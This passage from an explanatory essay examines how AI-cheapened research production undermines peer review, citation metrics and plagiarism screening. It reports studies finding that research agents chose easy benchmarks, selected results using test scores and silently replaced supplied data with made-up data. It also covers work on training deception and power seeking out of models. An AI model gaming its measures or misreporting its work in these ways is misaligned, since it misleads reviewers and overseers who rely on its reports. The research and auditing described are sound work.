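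Together with the researcher's type, they also determine the project's verified value, meaning the scientific contribution that the review can be expected to establish. The researcher wants as much verified value as possible, minus her production costs. The editor wants the most verified value in total from a limited number of reviewer hours. An hour spent on a strong project establishes more than an hour spent on a weak one, so the editor would like to give strong projects more scrutiny. But a weak researcher can imitate a strong one by producing a broader project. To prevent this, the editor has to keep to the following condition:

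extra verified value that a weak researcher gets by imitating a strong one ≤ extra cost of producing the broader project

Cheaper production reduces the right-hand side. The editor can then either raise it again by demanding more scope, which uses up reviewer hours, or reduce the left-hand side by giving strong projects less scrutiny than they merit and weak projects more. Achim proves that as production costs approach zero, keeping the left-hand side at any fixed level eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows.

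The main result is that beyond some level of technology, making papers even easier to produce cannot increase the knowledge that an editor can verify with a given number of reviewer hours, and may reduce it. Beyond that level, the only remaining incentive problem is that weak researchers may imitate strong ones, and easier production makes this worse. Any rules that work with the later technology would therefore also have worked with the earlier one, so the editor could have done at least as well before the technology improved.

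In the model, reviewers add to the loss by volunteering less time when an average hour of reviewing establishes less knowledge. Suppose that the burden of reviewing grows with the square of the hours, and that 1 percent more reviewer time would add half a percent to verified knowledge. A 3 percent loss from poorer screening then becomes a loss of about 4 percent after reviewers cut back.

The decline can stop if the editor reaches a point where it is best to treat all researchers alike, because making papers even easier to produce then has no further effect. Achim also gives conditions under which the decline continues indefinitely. Roughly, examining a broader project less deeply must save reviewers more time when the project is strong than when it is weak.

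In the model, the bottleneck arises because the editor loses information about who is doing good work. If the editor could see quality directly, making papers easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge or reviewer time, and might increase both. The model also has a fixed number of researchers, so a flood of papers isn't the cause.

The result depends on assumptions, some of which are doubtful:

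- AI makes research cheaper to produce but doesn't reduce the burden of reviewing it. If AI could do part of the checking, reviewers could verify more in the same time.
- AI doesn't make a weak researcher's project any better.
- The editor can judge a project only by its scope.
- Every researcher benefits from deeper review, because review certifies her contribution. Someone who knows that her paper is unsound would rather have as little review as possible, and extra scrutiny would not persuade her to submit an honest, modest paper.

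Achim proves that the threshold exists but does not estimate where it lies, so we cannot use the model to tell whether today's tools have passed it. Below the threshold, cheaper production may increase verified knowledge by making more projects worth doing. Even above it, a fall in verified knowledge does not have to leave everyone worse off, because society saves resources when research costs less.

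Past the threshold, early evidence of quality that authors cannot manipulate becomes more valuable to the editor as papers get easier to produce. Many automated screens don't provide such evidence, because an author can run the same tool on her draft and revise until it passes. In *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, Fourie models a journal's approval as a stamp on a paper. When some authors game the screening tool and others don't, the stamp's value depends on how hard it is to get past the tool, rather than on what the tool can detect.

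### How inaccurate reviews attract weaker papers

The signalling example assumed that every submitted paper is accepted, but a real author also considers her chance of rejection. Once AI is available, a paper costs the weak author 5 to produce, and acceptance is worth 10 to her. If accurate reviewers would give her a 30 percent chance of acceptance, submitting is worth only 3, so she doesn't submit. If overworked reviewers make so many mistakes that her chance rises to 60 percent, submitting is worth 6, so she does.

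*Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) models an author's decision whether to submit to an elite journal. Each author has a rough private sense of how good her paper is. She submits it if her chance of acceptance is greater than the cost of submitting divided by the value of publication. If publication is worth five times the cost, her chance must be above 20 percent. If the cost halves, the threshold falls to 10 percent. The journal has a fixed number of places and fills them with the papers that get the best review scores.

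In Bergstrom and Gross's model, less accurate review attracts more submissions, because random errors help weak papers at the expense of strong ones. They take that result from earlier work by Adda and Ottaviani, and add that more submissions also make review less accurate, because editors must ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less qualified people. This attracts still more submissions. Making papers easier to submit therefore increases the workload more than it would if review stayed equally accurate, and the workload takes longer to return to normal after a temporary surge.

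The loop gets stronger when there are several journals. An author who knows that reviews are unreliable learns little from a rejection, so she is more likely to submit the same paper to another journal.

Bergstrom and Gross do not expect this to lead every author to submit every paper. More submissions can even benefit a journal if its reviewers judge papers better than authors do, because the journal has more to choose from. In the cases that Bergstrom and Gross calculated for a single journal, desk-rejecting some papers helped authors, readers and reviewers. But journals that share a pool of reviewers will probably desk-reject too few papers, because each journal bears only part of the harm from tiring the reviewers out.

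Peer review can depend heavily on authors' own judgment of their papers. In an extreme case, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try an unlimited number of equally prestigious journals. Only those with the best papers submit, and they keep trying until a journal accepts their work. The reviewers' only effect is to discourage everyone else from submitting. Someone who submits a research agent's papers without reading them has no private knowledge of their quality, so an editor can learn nothing from the decision to submit.

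The model fits the effects of AI imperfectly. It describes the burden of submitting a finished paper, including the delay in publishing it, but AI shortens only the preparation. Bergstrom and Gross also take the quality of each manuscript as given, although authors may put less work into a paper when they expect careless reviews. Finally, they assume a fixed number of places, which is true of journals but not of preprint servers.

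### Goodhart's law and its four variants

A measure tends to become less informative when people aim at it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

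In the screening example, only the fall in precision from 41 to 17 percent illustrates Goodhart's law, because the screen's error rates had not changed when precision fell from 67 to 41 percent. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, and publishing has examples of all four.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a measure contains random error, even if everyone is honest. Papers get the highest scores partly because they are good and partly because they are lucky. In the peer review model from *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), the score from one full review has a correlation of about 0.54 with a paper's quality. If scores and quality both follow a bell curve, a journal that accepts the top 20 percent by score gets papers that average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean in score but only 0.76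 in quality. If submissions increase fivefold with the same mix of quality, and the journal accepts the same number of papers, it takes the top 4 percent and the averages rise to 2.15 and 1.16. The accepted papers are better, but the gap between their scores and their quality grows from 0.64 to 0.99 standard deviations.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure reaches values far outside the range in which it was useful. An editor may have noticed that papers with eight experiments are usually more thorough than papers with two. That pattern comes from a time when people had to set up each experiment. A paper with eighty experiments probably comes from a research agent that ran them automatically, and the editor has no reason to think it is ten times as thorough as a paper with eight.

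Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what made it informative. For example, careful researchers may be more likely both to share their code and to get sound results. If a journal makes code sharing compulsory, careless authors will share code too, and the editor can no longer recognise careful authors this way. The rule may still be worthwhile, because reviewers can run the code. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. Long answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but a developer who selects for length will get longer answers that are no better.

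In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. Authors who know that an editor likes a certain kind of abstract can write one for any paper. The person using the measure may have created the motive to exploit it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. If a university pays a bonus for each paper, its researchers have a reason to split one study into three.

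AI is likely to worsen the adversarial kind in particular. Manheim and Garrabrant note that all these effects matter more when people optimize harder for the measure, and a research agent can write many drafts and keep the one that scores best. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and proves that which one occurs depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. Such gaps used to be rare in publishing because few people would spend months polishing a worthless paper, but an agent can do it in hours.

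### What happened to polished writing

Writing style offers a test of the theory, because language models have made sophisticated prose almost effortless to produce. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints and 28,000 peer review reports. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of eventual publication among manuscripts written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted ones.

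Costly signalling explains why the old link between complex prose and research quality weakened, but not why it reversed, as Kusumegi and colleagues found. If anyone can produce complex prose without effort, it should be unrelated to the quality of the research, not a sign of lower quality.

One possible explanation is that authors use AI in different ways. A strong researcher might ask a model to correct her grammar, while a weak one might ask it to write the whole paper, which would probably produce more elaborate prose. Complex writing would then be a sign that the author had contributed little. Another possibility is that reviewers recognise the style of a language model and mark the paper down regardless of the quality of the research.

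The finding can't settle this, because publication is an imperfect measure of quality. The same problem affects the older pattern, because if editors used to prefer sophisticated prose, their taste explains some of the link between style and publication.

An editor can't simply reverse the old rule and distrust complex writing, because authors can just as easily ask a model for plain prose and would soon do so. The result also concerns only one proxy for quality. It supports the idea that a signal loses its value when it becomes easy to produce, but it doesn't test Achim's predictions about reviewers' time or verified knowledge.

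In hiring, Galdin and Silbert (2025), cited by Achim, found that generative AI made tailored job applications less informative and left employers less able to identify stronger workers. Editors reading abstracts have much the same problem as employers reading cover letters.

Losing a signal can be useful if the signal was unfair. An editor who judged papers by their English was partly measuring where the authors grew up. Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025), in *Bridging Language Barriers*, classified more than a million authors as native or non-native speakers of English and found that language models had narrowed the gap between the two groups in variety of vocabulary.

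Editors who can no longer judge a paper by its style may judge it by who wrote it. Jiang notes that overloaded editors often rely on an author's reputation or institution without realising it. These are harder to fake with a language model than good prose is, but relying on them puts newcomers at a disadvantage, including some of the non-native speakers whose papers now read as well as anyone else's.

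## How are length, citations and acceptances gamed?

An author's reputation depends partly on how many papers she has published, how often other researchers cite them, and which journals and conferences accepted them. Authors can game all three, and language models have made most of the methods easier. The models also help authors get a low score from the software that editors use to check for copied text.

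### Long papers and long publication lists

A long paper and a long publication list both used to take a lot of labour, which a research agent can now supply cheaply.

It is reasonable to suspect that reviewers reward length for its own sake, but the studies discussed here don't establish it. Longer papers often contain more research, so they could do better even if reviewers ignored length. Separating the two effects would require giving human or AI reviewers the same study written up at different lengths. The FARS ratings can't replace such a test, because Analemma told its panel not to mark papers down for being short. Even a proper experiment would need careful interpretation, because a longer version may explain the method better, and Wang and colleagues point out that clearer writing can change a score while the science stays the same.

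There is better evidence about how the number of papers is gamed. Authors were splitting studies into several papers long before AI. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarises a 2006 article in which Ronald Kostoff examined a large database of papers on fractals. He found few outright duplicates, but many cases where work that would once have made one comprehensive paper had become several, each covering a different range of parameters. He attributed this largely to researchers being judged by their publication counts.

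arXiv's complaints about thin papers and split studies are a continuation of the same habit. According to Gault, arXiv says that AI tools now make it easy to flood the server with such papers, and that many submissions don't meet its standards. Earlier, it had complained about review articles, which used to be rare and good. Many of the new ones were little more than an "annotated bibliography", as the technology site The Decoder reported.

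Formulaic papers based on one public dataset have multiplied quickly. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, searched for simple studies that used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which collects health data on Americans. They found an average of 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Many related a disease with several causes to a single factor, used only part of the available data without good reason, and did not account for chance findings. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, describe a similar surge across open health datasets, with many misleading or biologically implausible results.

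It is easy to produce chance findings from a survey like this. Testing 200 possible causes against 150 diseases means testing 30,000 pairs. At the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, about 1,500 pairs would look significant even if none of the relationships were real, and a language model could write a paper about each.

A hiring committee can remove much of the reward for splitting a study into several papers by reading a few papers that the candidate has chosen and ignoring how many there are in total. An editor has fewer options, because each paper may look reasonable by itself. To detect the splitting, the editor would need to know what else the authors have written from the same data.

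### Similarity scores

Programs such as iThenticate compare a manuscript with published text and report the percentage that matches. A low score never proved that the research was new. But rewording a whole paper by hand is tedious, so copied papers tended to match their source closely enough for an editor to notice.

In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) looked for duplicates by comparing topics instead of wording. They found 3,465 NHANES papers from January 2021 to July 2025 whose titles combined a possible cause, such as diet, with an outcome, such as kidney disease. They read the titles and abstracts, and called papers redundant if they related the same cause to the same outcome in the same national population, with only small differences such as the survey years or age range. By this definition, 411 papers (12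 percent) were redundant. Three combinations had six papers each, and in 67 cases the same journal had published the same analysis more than once.

The number of redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. If authors had chosen their topics as before, chance overlaps would have roughly doubled too. However, the rise doesn't prove deliberate copying, because if many more authors turned to simple analyses of fashionable topics, they would often have chosen the same one independently. Authors often submitted the matching papers at about the same time, which could mean that one organisation was selling variants of a study or that several teams had the same obvious idea.

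Maupin and colleagues also tested whether a language model could disguise a copy. They took three much-duplicated topics and had models rewrite published papers on each, telling them to avoid the original wording. They then changed the supposed study population and adjusted the numbers to fit. Each fake took about two hours. iThenticate gave the fakes overall similarity scores of 26, 19 and 14 percent, excluding reference lists, and no single source accounted for more than 5 percent of the text. None would have raised an automatic warning under the publisher guidance they followed. This was a pilot with only three papers, and no editor or reviewer saw them, so it shows that the software can miss a rewritten study but not that a journal would have accepted it.

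An editor can catch more of these papers by searching for the same dataset, cause and outcome, much as Maupin and colleagues did. The search works well for formulaic health research, where the title usually names all three. It would work less well for a mathematical proof or a new algorithm, which authors can describe in many ways.

### Planted and purchased citations

Researchers usually cite papers they have found useful, so a high citation count once suggested that many independent experts valued the work. But even honest citations can go to unsound research. Maupin and colleagues found three NHANES papers that linked low vitamin D to depression, and a more thorough one in which the link disappeared after its authors accounted for diet and access to food. The three simple papers had 30 citations in total, and the thorough one had 2. These are only four papers, and older papers have had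 more time to collect citations.

Citations are also easy to make up. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, invented a scientist and a university for him, then had ChatGPT write 20 papers under his name. The papers cited one another, and some also cited nonexistent papers by him. Three preprint servers accepted the papers, although one deleted them two weeks later. Google Scholar credited the scientist with 380 citations and ranked him 36th in the world in his field. It kept counting the citations from the deleted papers.

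When an author's papers all cite each other, citations grow much faster than the number of papers. If 20 papers each cite the other 19, they produce 20 × 19 = 380 citations, while 100 papers produce 9,900. Those 100 papers also give their author an h-index of 99, meaning that 99 of her papers have at least 99 citations each, which few real scientists achieve.

Ibrahim and colleagues then bought 50 citations for their invented scientist from a company that offered to raise citation counts. The citations came from five papers, four of them in one special issue of a journal that mostly covers chemistry, although the scientist's supposed subject was fake news. Two of the five papers cited nothing from their reference lists in the text. ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, a post from a publishers' association, reports that such companies now sell packages of 10, 25 or 50 citations.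 It suggests that AI may have led them to sell citations, because authors no longer need to pay someone to write their papers.

Researchers have long known that Google Scholar's citation counts can be manipulated. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013), in *The Google Scholar Experiment*, raised their own counts by planting false papers, and Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, complained that Google had apparently done nothing since. This matters because universities use these counts. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed staff at ten leading universities, and most respondents said they considered citations when judging candidates. Of these, more than 60 percent took the figures mainly from Google Scholar. However, only 574 of more than 30,000 people replied, and they may not be typical.

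### Spotting suspicious citations

Ibrahim and colleagues collected 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles and picked out five authors with very unusual citation patterns. One had received exactly 45 citations from each of the ten papers that cited him most, all to the same 45 works. To find such cases, they propose a citation concentration index, which is the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite the author at least *n* times. Among 900 randomly chosen authors the highest value was 25, while the five suspicious authors had values from 23 to 45.

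Famous scientists can also score high, because other researchers often cite many of their works together. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore multiply the index by the share of an author's citations that come from those *n* papers. No Nobel laureate scored above 2 on this adjusted index, whereas four scientists involved in known scandals all scored above 5.

The index detects authors who buy many citations more easily than those who buy a few. Suppose an author with 500 genuine citations, each from a different paper, buys 50 more from five papers that cite her ten times each. Her index is 5, and her adjusted index is 5 × 50/550, or about 0.45, which is too low to attract attention. A seller could evade the index completely by putting only one citation to each customer in each paper.

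Shared reference lists can expose citation sellers. Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, collected 2,988 papers from five suspicious accounts on ResearchGate, a social network for researchers, and found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. One author got 224 of their 436 citations from these groups. A comparison set of about 35,000 physics papers contained 309 such groups, most of them small, which is about a ninth as many per paper. The reference lists in both sets were incomplete, so some may have looked identical only because the references that differed were missing. A seller could also avoid detection by using a language model to vary the lists.

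Neither method shows who paid. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes how three computer scientists found a reworded copy of their preprint under the names of nonexistent people. The copy cited many irrelevant works by a few researchers. Two of them denied involvement and had asked for papers to be taken down. Someone could plant citations to a rival's work to make the rival look like a cheat, so an editor should not punish an author merely for receiving suspicious citations.

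A committee can exclude such citations without accusing anyone, for example by using a database such as Scopus, which indexes only journals that an independent board has selected. In their peak years, the five suspicious authors had 96 percent fewer citations on Scopus than on Google Scholar, compared with 43 percent fewer for similar authors. But such databases can undercount fields like computer science, where much of the important work appears at conferences.

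### Training AI on citations

A new paper has no citations yet, so a screener who wants to use them has to predict them. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model learned to do this from about 720,000 pairs of arXiv papers. Each pair came from the same field and period, but one paper had many more citations. The model had to pick that paper from only the titles, abstracts and dates.

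The best version of the model was right on 82.7 percent of test pairs. Tong and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would have scored about 25 percent. The model did equally well on papers published after its training period, and it also learned to predict which of two conference submissions reviewers had scored higher. It is evidently good at recognising research that the scientific community will like.

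Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. The second model wrote several ideas at a time, the judge compared each with the others, and training rewarded the ideas that won most often. A panel of three other language models chose the trained model's ideas over the untrained model's in 81.5 percent of cases.

Most of that improvement did not depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues trained the second model with a judge that had not learned from citation data, its ideas still won 73 percent of the time. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 points, and more on newer papers. The second model may partly have learned to write the kind of abstract that language models rate highly. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas. In the earlier experiment, AI-generated ideas lost their advantage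 when people carried them out.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, trained a similar system and tried to make the test less circular. They compared its ideas with real past ideas for the same research goal and weighted each comparison by how well cited the past idea was. This ties the test to evidence from outside the models, but that evidence is still citations.

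A model that judges papers by only their titles and abstracts cannot check whether the experiments support the claims. If a journal screened with one, an author with access to a similar model could generate a hundred abstracts for one weak study and submit the one with the best score.

### What acceptance tells an editor

Acceptance by a good journal or conference means that a few experts read the paper and approved of it. Some evidence suggests that acceptance once identified more influential work. *Influence of Reviewer Interaction Network on Long-term Citations* (2017) found that papers accepted by the *Journal of High Energy Physics* later had more citations on average than papers it rejected that another journal published. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found that a conference's selectivity correlated strongly with how often researchers cited its typical paper.

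But reviewers may not deserve the credit. The computer systems study notes that authors may send their weaker papers to easier conferences, and that a prestigious conference makes its papers more visible. Data from machine-learning conferences, which make many review scores public, suggest that visibility is the better explanation. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found a correlation of 0.46 between review scores and citation rates at ICLR 2020, but most of this came from the difference between accepted and rejected papers, and the correlation within each group was small. The study appeared in the same year as the conference, so it counted only early citations, which probably depend most on publicity.

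Other results suggest that acceptance can have only a weak effect on citations. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) reports that rejection from ICLR between 2017 and 2019 made no apparent difference to a paper's citations, partly because other venues could accept it later. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) found no significant correlation between quality scores and citations among papers accepted at NeurIPS 2014. These results don't show that reviewers failed to recognise sound work, because a paper's citations need not reflect its soundness.

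A single acceptance proves little about a paper or the system that wrote it. The AI Scientist-v2, a research agent, got one of three papers past the reviewers of a conference workshop. Workshops are small meetings attached to a conference, and they usually have a lower bar than the conference itself. The result showed that an AI system could produce a paper that such reviewers would accept, but not that the paper was sound or that a main conference would have taken it. It also left the system's success rate very uncertain, because one success in three papers is consistent with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1 to 90 percent.

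### Resubmitting until somebody accepts

An author can get an unsound paper accepted by resubmitting it until one group of reviewers misses its flaws. Suppose the paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance at each venue, and the decisions are independent. If she submits it to ten venues, the chance that all of them reject it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one accepts it is about 65 percent. The table compares this paper with a sound one that has a 50 percent chance at each venue.

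| Venues tried | Unsound paper accepted | Sound paper accepted | Sound chance divided by unsound chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 27% | 88% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 41% | 97% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 65% | 99.9% | 1.5 |

The last column is the multiplier *s*/*f* from the previous section. Acceptance at the first attempt multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 5, but acceptance somewhere within ten attempts multiplies them by only 1.5. An unsound paper also takes up more of reviewers' time, averaging 6.5 rounds of review compared with 2 for a sound one.

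Real decisions are not fully independent, because different reviewers may spot the same obvious fault. If half of all unsound papers have a fault that every reviewer notices, and the other half have a 20 percent chance of acceptance at each attempt, the average chance at the first attempt is still 10 percent, but only 45 percent get in within ten attempts. But an author who uses each set of reviews to hide the faults better will improve her chances.

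Paper mills, companies that sell fake or worthless papers, save time by sending the same manuscript to several journals at once, according to *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*, whereas honest authors resubmit to one venue at a time. Publishers have begun to share information about submissions to catch this, but a language model can reword each copy. The same article recommends that journals require authors to post a preprint showing where and when they submitted the paper. Editors could then see earlier attempts, although an author could use a false name to start with a clean record.

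### Denominator gaming

Authors could also benefit from submitting weak papers that they expect to be rejected. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, describes this risk for conferences that accept roughly the same percentage of papers every year. An attacker could submit many AI-written papers, and the conference would have to accept more papers in total to keep its rate steady. Reviewers would reject the AI-written papers, so the extra places would go to genuine ones, including the attacker's own.

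Suppose a conference accepts 25 percent of 10,000 genuine submissions, or 2,500 papers. If an attacker adds 2,000 fakes and the conference still accepts 25 percent, it now takes 3,000 papers. If all of these are genuine, the acceptance rate for genuine papers has risen to 30 percent. In general:

acceptance rate for genuine papers = target rate × (1 + fake papers / genuine papers)

Shan and colleagues predict this threat but report no case of it. They had an AI system write one paper, register an account and submit the paper to a conference platform, and then they withdrew the paper immediately. This shows that a program can complete each step, but not that it could do so thousands of times unnoticed.

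The attacker also gets only a share of the benefit, because the extra acceptances are spread across everyone's papers. An attacker with ten average papers would expect three acceptances instead of 2.5. At the lowest costs that Shan and colleagues cite, a little over $3 to write and submit each fake, 2,000 fakes would cost about $6,700, or more than $13,000 per additional acceptance. The attack would most benefit someone whose papers would otherwise narrowly miss acceptance. If reviewers ranked papers perfectly, the 500 extra places would go to those ranked from 2,501 to 3,000, and an attacker with ten papers in that range would get all ten accepted.

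This depends on whether conferences aim for a fixed acceptance rate. Shan and colleagues show that the rate at NeurIPS stayed within about half a percentage point of 25.5 percent in most years from 2021 to 2025, while the rate at AAAI, another large conference, varied much more. A stable rate could result from a target, but a constant standard would also produce one if the mix of good and bad submissions didn't change.

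With an absolute standard, the conference would accept every paper above a fixed level of quality, however many arrived. In the example, its overall acceptance rate would drop to 21 percent, but it would still accept 2,500 genuine papers, so the attacker would gain nothing. Such a standard would be hard to maintain because reviewers would have to apply it consistently from year to year, and they often disagree about a single paper.

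Shan and colleagues propose that the conference instead announce in advance roughly how many papers it will accept. This also removes the incentive and is easier to enforce, but it could force the conference to reject good papers in a strong year. Under either rule, someone who wanted to disrupt the conference could still submit 2,000 fake papers, which would require 6,000 extra reviews at three per paper.

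## Do AI research agents game their own measures of success?

Gaming can begin before the paper is written, while a research agent is still running experiments. An agent told to produce a good result can pick an easy benchmark (a standard test for comparing methods), a metric that favors its method, or the luckiest of many runs. Every number in the resulting paper may come from a real experiment, but readers cannot see the experiments the agent left out.

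### One lucky run in twenty

Suppose an agent tests a useless training method 20 times, with slightly different settings each time, at the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Each test has a 5 percent chance of a false success. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. With 100 tests, the chance is over 99 percent.

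Readers who know about all 20 tests can correct for them, most simply by dividing the 5 percent significance threshold by 20, which gives 0.25 percent. They would have no reason to do this if they saw only the successful test.

Picking the best of many results also inflates ordinary scores, through the regressional Goodhart effect described earlier. If 20 equally good models get scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will on average be about 1.9 points too high. Trying many versions and keeping the best is still a sensible way to find a good method, as long as the final score comes from data that wasn't used to choose the method.

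### Four faults in two research agents

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, for four faults: choosing favourable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and reporting only the best outcomes. They invented a task that neither system could have seen before, in which a program must decide whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule.

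The researchers tested how the systems choose benchmarks by offering each one 20 datasets of varying difficulty, with the best earlier score on each, and asking it to pick four. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82 percent of the time, regardless of the list's order. The AI Scientist-v2 chose from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47 percent of the time when it could see the earlier scores, and 18 percent when it could not. Choosing easy datasets makes a method's accuracy look high, but it also makes earlier work harder to beat, because high earlier scores leave little room for improvement.

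To detect leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20 or 30 percent of the test labels. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80 or 70 percent. The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100 percent in three of its 20 runs and 97 percent in a fourth. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, but had not looked at the test answers. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs and did not disclose it in either paper.

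The test for metric misuse used two equally valid measures of accuracy, with errors in the test data that lowered one more than the other. Neither system favoured the measure that made its results look better. When the instructions listed one measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the ten where that measure gave the worse result. The AI Scientist-v2 reported something other than the two measures in 16 of 40 runs.

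The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which experiments to report. Machine-learning researchers normally use a validation set to choose between versions of a model and keep a separate test set for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five candidate projects that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

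| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist-v2, original scores | The AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

The reversed scores are artificial, and a careful researcher might also distrust a model that did well in validation and badly on the test. But a test score that has helped pick the winner overstates how well the winner will do on new data, so both systems have the lucky-run problem built in. Two systems from 2025 and one invented task can't show how common these faults are in current agents, but any developer can check whether an agent's selection step has access to the test scores.

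### What the code and logs reveal

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find the faults. It had separate instructions for each fault and judged 200 projects per fault, half of which had that fault. When a fault was rare or absent, such as leakage, the researchers planted it by hand.

In the September 2025 version of the study, the auditor was right 51 percent of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance. When it also saw the code and the execution traces (records of what code ran, in what order and with what output), it was right 74 percent of the time. It also caught 67 percent of the projects with selective reporting, up from 32 percent with the paper alone, with almost no change in false alarms.

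A venue would learn more from a pass if the auditor had the code and traces. With only the paper, the auditor passed 56 percent of the clean projects and 53 percent of the faulty ones, so by the odds formula from earlier, a pass multiplied the odds that a project was clean by only 1.05. With the code and traces, it passed 70 percent of the clean projects and 22 percent of the faulty ones, so a pass multiplied those odds by 3.2.

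The auditor still flagged 30 percent of the clean projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22 percent of the auditor's flags would be correct. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a similar result by Chelate and Heuer, whose AI reviewers caught planted errors in statistical work almost every time but also flagged 17 to 50 percent of the correct scripts. A venue could use such an auditor to decide which projects a person should inspect, but it should not reject papers based on the auditor's flags alone. People with access to the files can also miss problems, as the FARS integrity audit suggested.

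### Laboratories that score their own agents

AI companies have the same screening problem internally. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that look for ways to train misbehaviour out of language models. Each agent runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and costs about $4 an hour in model use. Five of them work on one kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours and typically try 150 to 200 methods, far more than anyone would want to check by hand.

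The agents are scored on three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores 0, although the ordinary average would be 60 percent. This stops an agent from scoring well while neglecting a difficult benchmark. A method is also disqualified if it makes the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

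| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the winning method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answers | 60% |
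| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

These scores could still come from methods that work only on the benchmarks used. Chen and colleagues therefore hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the top method beat the untreated model on these hidden benchmarks in all ten cases. They also used Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the treated models did better in almost every comparison. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement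 did not generalise.

The Petri results are the strongest evidence because Chen and colleagues selected nothing on Petri, whereas they used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to test further. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But the agent was optimising its Petri score in that experiment, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

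### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

The contest favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the agents' score and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, so the agents had a very low score to beat.

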